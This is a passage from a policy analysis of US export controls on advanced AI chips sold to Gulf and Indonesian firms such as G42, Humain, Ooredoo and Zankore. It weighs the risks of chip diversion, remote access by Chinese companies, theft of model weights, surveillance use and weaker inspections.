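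Congress could still tighten the rules. In November 2026, leading members of both parties wanted to attach chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Hancock reported that the scandal around the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had given supporters of such bills a new argument.

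### What G42, Humain and their governments have promised

The best-documented promises are about money. The UAE has reaffirmed a commitment to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). After the 2025 approvals, G42's Peng Xiao similarly promised that the company would match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE (The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*). Neither statement includes a ratio or a deadline, so it's hard to say what would break either promise. Saudi Arabia raised its own US investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion the day before the approvals, but the Commerce Department's statement did not make Humain's chips conditional on it.

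The UAE has also published its commitment to prevent diversion. Both companies are publicly known to face security and reporting requirements, but the content of those requirements has not been published. According to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*, G42 says its chips will operate under a "Regulated Technology Environment", a compliance system that it developed and that was approved under BIS guidelines. An outsider can't tell from the name which customers the system would exclude.

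Al Majalla, a Saudi-owned magazine, reported that Washington had explicitly prohibited Chinese equipment in Saudi data centres and that the agreement confined the chips to pre-approved uses. The talks also covered storage, levels of access and US oversight of the chips in operation. Some of these may have been American requests that never became conditions, since the same article reports that Saudi Arabia rejected anything that compromised its technological sovereignty. It also says American companies manage the Gulf's data centres, which fits Amazon's planned AI Zone but not Humain, which operates its own cloud. According to press reports on Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42, G42 similarly promised to remove Chinese equipment.

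Two further assurances are largely inferred. One is that G42 must stay out of Chinese AI. Its sale of Chinese investments is public, but any duty to avoid new ones would be in its licences or in the agreement between the governments. The other is that Humain and G42 screen their customers, because BIS could hardly keep the computing away from Chinese companies without checks on who rents it. It is unknown how thorough the checks must be or whether they extend to a customer's own customers.

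US law keeps licence applications and their terms confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Outsiders therefore cannot see how often G42 and Humain must report, whether American officials may inspect the data halls without notice, or what would happen to chips already installed if a company broke its promises.

### Where this leaves Ooredoo

Ooredoo's AI cloud in Doha runs on Hopper GPUs. The main data centre versions, such as the H100, are subject to US export controls, and Qatar is still in country group D:4 in BIS's current *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The chips therefore very probably arrived under a licence, though this is an inference from the rules. Of the six countries in Ooredoo's 2024 plan with Nvidia, Kuwait and Oman are also in D:4, while Algeria, Tunisia and the Maldives are in none of the D groups.

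Qatar has no equivalent of the UAE's exemption. In January 2026 it signed Pax Silica, a non-binding US-led declaration on AI supply chains, but this did not change its place in the export rules. Even if the US copied the UAE rule for Qatar, Ooredoo would benefit only if BIS listed it by name, because the rule excludes unlisted state-owned corporations and the Qatari state owns most of Ooredoo.

The agreement with Oracle doesn't remove the need for a licence either. Oracle is exempt in the UAE but not in Qatar, so any controlled GPUs that it or a server maker sends for Ooredoo's Alloy cloud need a licence. The exporter is responsible to BIS for meeting the licence conditions. BIS could also impose conditions directly on Ooredoo, because it would receive and operate the machines. Oracle would take on more responsibility if it exported or owned the servers, but supplying the cloud software doesn't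 by itself make it responsible for what Ooredoo's customers do with the chips.

Zankore can get chips more easily because Indonesia is in none of the D groups. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Ooredoo expects further demand, aren't in them either. This helps because Zankore's loan is for GPUs across Southeast Asia, according to Tanner in *Zankore lands US$3.1b loan facility to finance Nvidia-powered AI platform*. Zankore can therefore import Nvidia's best chips without a licence as long as it isn't a Chinese company under the rules.

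Zankore's ownership could affect whether it needs a US licence. The "Hutchison" in Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is CK Hutchison, a Hong Kong conglomerate, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. When the Indonesian operator took its present form in 2022, Ooredoo and CK Hutchison each owned half of the holding company that controls it. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a licence is necessary anywhere in the world if the recipient's "ultimate parent" has its headquarters in China. CK Hutchison is probably not Zankore's ultimate parent, since Ooredoo owns 49% of the venture directly and shares control of Indosat. Lenders would still want their lawyers to settle the question, and Mayer Brown did advise them on export controls.

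The lenders also face a risk that Zankore cannot control. Its freedom to import chips depends on BIS's decision not to enforce a requirement that remains in the regulations, and BIS has said it will replace that requirement. Zankore plans to buy GPUs in phases over several years, so a new rule could require licences for the later phases after the banks have lent money for the first.

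## Whether computing spread across the Gulf is a governance or proliferation risk

When more countries and companies own AI computing, as G42, Humain and Ooredoo now do, more governments and companies decide who uses the chips. One owner can also split its machines among more buildings, as the UAE may do with its campus after the Iranian attacks, which gives inspectors more places to check. Nearly all the published argument is about the increase in owners. Critics fear that chips will be smuggled to China, that Chinese companies will rent them, that thieves will copy AI models, that Gulf governments will use the computing for surveillance or war, and that Washington will lose influence.

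### The case for selling the chips

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for chip exports in a January 2026 memo, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*. He describes the rivalry with China as a "compute marathon" and argues that the US should add capacity through partners abroad because more computing produces more capable AI. He considers the 35,000 chips approved for each company modest, since a gigawatt of capacity needs about 500,000. He thinks the approvals matter mainly because they open a legal route to much larger sales.

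A Middle East Institute primer (2026) adds that Gulf data centres running American chips and software would spread American standards across the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa, giving those regions an alternative to Chinese suppliers. Some critics of the deals accept part of this. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that the US should be the preferred partner for computing because countries rarely abandon infrastructure once they have it. But she wants the world's largest data centres to stay in the US, since those are where new capabilities with security implications are most likely to appear.

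Soliman's argument works only if Gulf chips add to total computing capacity. If chips are scarce, a GPU sent to Riyadh is unavailable to Texas. But if electricity is the bottleneck, the GPU can run in Riyadh while a site in Texas waits for a grid connection. Soliman's premise is plausible, since Janet Egan thought in 2025 that energy and permits were holding back American construction, and AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) describes Silicon Valley as exploring a move of some computing abroad.

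The war has weakened the UAE's appeal as a place to build data centres. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), connecting a 100 MW data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the US. A six-month delay would make the UAE slower than the US. Together with higher construction costs and war insurance, that delay would probably push returns in the UAE below those in the US.

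Soliman also asks the Commerce Department to publish the security and reporting requirements for G42 and Humain, so that investors know what to expect and all partners meet the same standard. Publication would also help address the concerns of critics such as Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), who told The Cipher Brief that it was "a bit hazy" what the controls were and how the department would enforce them. It would matter more for Humain than for G42, which has been able to receive new chips without a licence since July 2026.

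### Diversion of chips

Janet Egan thinks inspections and location tracking can control smuggling fairly well. Large hardware is also harder to smuggle. G42 and Humain were each approved for 35,000 GB300s, enough to fill nearly 500 racks. If one rack disappeared from a working data centre, the power readings would change and customers would probably notice. Ooredoo's Hopper GPUs in Doha would be easier to smuggle, because Hoppers usually come in smaller servers of eight. But there are far fewer of them, and Ooredoo would be risking its access to every later generation.

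Neither Egan nor Adamson cited a case of a Gulf data centre losing chips this way. Egan's example of failed controls came from Taiwan, where TSMC made chips for a shell company acting for Huawei. The deception happened before delivery, when TSMC failed to find out who the buyer was. A little-known reseller therefore seems a more likely source of smuggled chips than G42 or Humain, whose buildings American officials can visit.

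Congress may require further checks. One version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. One option is a location check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, but it can't show who is using the chip. A law of this kind became more likely on 3 December, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

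### Remote access by Chinese companies

Egan worries more about remote access. A company in Shanghai can train a model on GPUs in another country without owning them. She said that, as of May 2025, even American cloud companies had no duty to investigate their customers in depth, and that a barred company could rent through a shell company.

Ooredoo's Indonesian affiliate, Indosat, has already rented advanced chips to a Chinese company. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Indosat bought 32 racks of Nvidia GB200s, or 2,304 chips, from the US server maker Aivres for about $100 million. Before the sale, Aivres found Indosat a customer in INF Tech, a Shanghai startup developing AI for finance and health. The servers were in Jakarta by October 2025. INF Tech's founder also heads the AI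 institute at Fudan University, whose representatives reportedly joined the negotiations.

INF Tech's rental deal was legal, according to lawyers. US rules restrict shipments of chips, and these chips went to an Indonesian company. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* explains that the licence requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. The exporter would therefore have needed a licence if INF Tech had bought the same racks for the same building, but INF Tech got much the same computing without one by renting.

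INF Tech says it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers have to meet the same requirements. These statements answer any charge that Indosat broke the rules, but not the critics' objection that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state.

Zankore, which Sinha chairs, could do the same on a much larger scale. It plans to fill its first 200 MW or so with GB300s, according to w.media's *Indosat, Ooredoo, Nokia & NVIDIA partner to build 1GW AI factory*. That is roughly 100,000 chips, more than 40 times what INF Tech rented. Zankore is intended to serve the Asia-Pacific market, according to the Jakarta Post's *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia Pacific’s AI demand* (2026). Ooredoo's chief executive says Zankore picks tenants by reputation and balance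 sheet, and a Chinese company could meet both criteria. The lenders may have insisted on stricter limits, but neither they nor Zankore has published any.

The July exemption for the UAE may have given G42 more legal freedom than Humain to rent chips to Chinese companies. Humain still depends on licences, which very probably require it to screen its customers. Just Security argues that the exemption removed the limits on Chinese remote access for G42, because the US had imposed them through licences. The rule in the Federal Register requires every end user to be on the approved list, which would keep out Chinese cloud customers if renting a chip made someone an end user, but the Indosat deal suggests that it doesn't. G42 still has a strong reason not to rent to Chinese companies, at least until BIS decides whether to extend the company's exemption beyond April 2027.

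### Whether Ooredoo is big enough to matter

Ooredoo's cloud in Doha is too small to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Even with 5,000 Hopper GPUs, which is probably an overestimate, it would provide about 2% of the computing that Epoch AI expects from the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ooredoo Launches Sovereign AI Cloud in Qatar Powered by Nvidia GPUs* lists energy, finance, logistics and healthcare among the sectors the cloud is meant to serve. But 5,000 Hoppers would have nearly the computing power of the 2,304 newer chips in Jakarta, so a cloud of that size could interest a Chinese startup.

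On remote access, Ooredoo's investment in Zankore, outside the Gulf, looks riskier than anything Ooredoo runs in Qatar. Zankore's first 200 MW would match the first phase of Stargate UAE in power and type of chip, and 1 GW would match the whole project. One customer renting most of that capacity could train a very large model, although Zankore plans to spread its GPUs over several providers' buildings, which would make a single large training run harder. Zankore is also in Indonesia, where BIS doesn't enforce the licence requirement against most companies.

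Security analysts seem to have paid little attention to the Doha cloud. Current Analysis' *Significance of Ooredoo-Nvidia Tie-Up Extends Beyond the Deal Itself* (2024) discusses Ooredoo as a business rather than a security risk. It points out that each of the group's national companies could set up its own local cloud, which would spread a modest number of chips across up to six legal systems. Gulf News' *Qatar’s Ooredoo inks key Middle East AI deal* (2024) mentions that Washington was then slowing large chip shipments to the region for a security review, but does not assess Ooredoo's own security. Any judgement of the risk in Doha is therefore an inference from the cloud's size, its customers and the export rules.

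### Theft of model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, a company has to put a copy of the weights on machines there, and anyone who steals that copy has the model without paying to train it. Just Security argues that the July rule may make weights harder to protect, because the US government can now see less of what happens in the Gulf and has less legal authority there. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* also lists theft of American intellectual property among the risks. Neither cites an actual theft from a Gulf data centre.

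This risk depends much more on which models a data centre hosts than on its size. Even a very large model fits in one rack of 72 GB300s, so a 1 MW site running a secret model exposes as much to theft as a 200 MW site running the same one. OpenAI could run its own models at Stargate UAE, and xAI could do the same at its planned Saudi site. Ooredoo's customers in Doha can build their own models or use publicly downloadable ones, which nobody needs to steal. If Ooredoo's Oracle cloud starts running unreleased or closed models on its own servers, even a small installation will need very good security.

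An American operator improves security because it controls the software and decides which staff can access the model weights. Adamson visited a data centre in the UAE and found its controls robust in many ways. She said many such sites bar Chinese nationals from entering. But guards and entry rules work best against outsiders, and the host government has power over the building, the electricity and foreign engineers' residence permits. If the UAE itself wanted to copy a model, an American operator would make that harder but probably not impossible.

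### Surveillance and military use

Adamson also worries about the Gulf governments themselves, which she describes as non-democratic, with a history of surveillance and human rights abuses. The July rule lets the UAE's government agencies, explicitly including its defence ministry and armed forces, buy AI chips without a licence. BIS's separate restrictions on dangerous uses still apply, but the agency will receive fewer applications in which buyers have to state their purpose.

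Gulf states' laws offer only partial protection. They cover personal data and cybercrime, but as of November 2025 no Gulf state had a general AI law like the EU's, according to *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025). The paper also calls for closer oversight of how public bodies handle data.

A few hundred GPUs could support a lot of surveillance, because recognising faces or transcribing phone calls takes far less computing than training a frontier model. The known government uses of Humain's cloud are ordinary administrative tasks, such as fraud detection and business registration, and there is no public sign that Qatar uses Ooredoo's cloud to watch people. But Ooredoo is a state-controlled telecoms company that sells AI computing to government bodies, so the state would have the means to do so. Sovereign compute also makes outside oversight harder,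 because it is meant to keep data under local control.

Egan replies that the US can't make democracy a condition of every deal and should look at where interests align. Refusing to sell would also achieve less than it seems to, because a government that wanted to monitor its population could buy much of what it needed from Chinese companies. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have built data centres, powered telecoms networks and exported AI governance tools across Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain.

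### Loss of American leverage

Adamson calls advanced chips one of Washington's biggest sources of bargaining power and warns that once they have gone abroad, "you really are not getting them back anytime soon". Just Security likewise complains that the US gave up control over the UAE's computing through the July exemption, apparently without getting new security commitments in return. Washington would gain more oversight if G42 becomes an American company as planned.

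The US keeps some leverage because each generation of AI chips is soon replaced by a better one, which is also part of Soliman's case for quick deliveries. G42 and Humain will therefore have to keep buying if they want to stay near the frontier, and Washington could refuse their next order. That threat is much weaker against a buyer that already has all the computing it needs, such as a security service running ordinary surveillance software.

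Washington can also act through the companies that run the data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the US to estimate how often a foreign government might have authority over the operator. It concludes that Washington can use operators to regulate chips already abroad, which is hard to do with export controls. In May 2025 Adamson said that American cloud companies were operating about 80% of the capacity going to the UAE.

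Despite its size, Stargate UAE is easier for the US to oversee through its courts than Humain's or Ooredoo's clouds. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will run it, and a US court can order either to hand over records or drop a customer. Humain and Ooredoo run their own clouds, so a US court has no American operator to order. Oracle supplies software to Ooredoo but may know little about who uses the service.

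An American operator makes customers easier to check, but it can also give the host country some influence over American policy. If OpenAI comes to depend on hundreds of megawatts of computing in Abu Dhabi, it will have a reason to lobby Washington on the UAE's behalf. The UAE could also threaten to close the site.

### What more sites would do to oversight

Splitting one owner's computing among more sites makes inspection slower and chip counting less reliable. If G42 had its chips in ten buildings instead of two, for example, inspectors who visited one building a week could count the same racks twice when somebody moved them between visits. To avoid this, they would have to check serial numbers or visit several sites on the same day.

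The Chip Security Act might not solve this. It lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one mechanism, but Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, argues that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice because the owner could otherwise move incriminating equipment first. More sites make that problem worse. A timed signal can probably show whether a chip is in Abu Dhabi or Shanghai, but it may not show which building in an emirate it is in. The UAE exemption adds a difficulty because the Federal Register leaves the address column blank for G42 and Core42.

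Zankore plans to own GPUs in buildings that belong to other companies, so an inspector may need permission from both Zankore and the landlord. In Qatar, by contrast, Ooredoo's AI cloud is small and runs in the data centres of its affiliate, Syntys.

Spreading AI computing across more sites makes it less vulnerable to missiles. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* cites the 2019 strikes on a single Saudi oil plant, Abqaiq, which briefly halted nearly half of the kingdom's production. A country that put all its AI computing in one place would be similarly exposed. But each extra site also needs guards, trusted staff and secure network links, and each one that holds a copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves.

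The UAE is considering underground halls, which would protect the machines even better but also hide them from the satellite images that outside researchers use to estimate how much computing a country has. If the UAE builds them, Washington should settle its inspection rights before the chips arrive.
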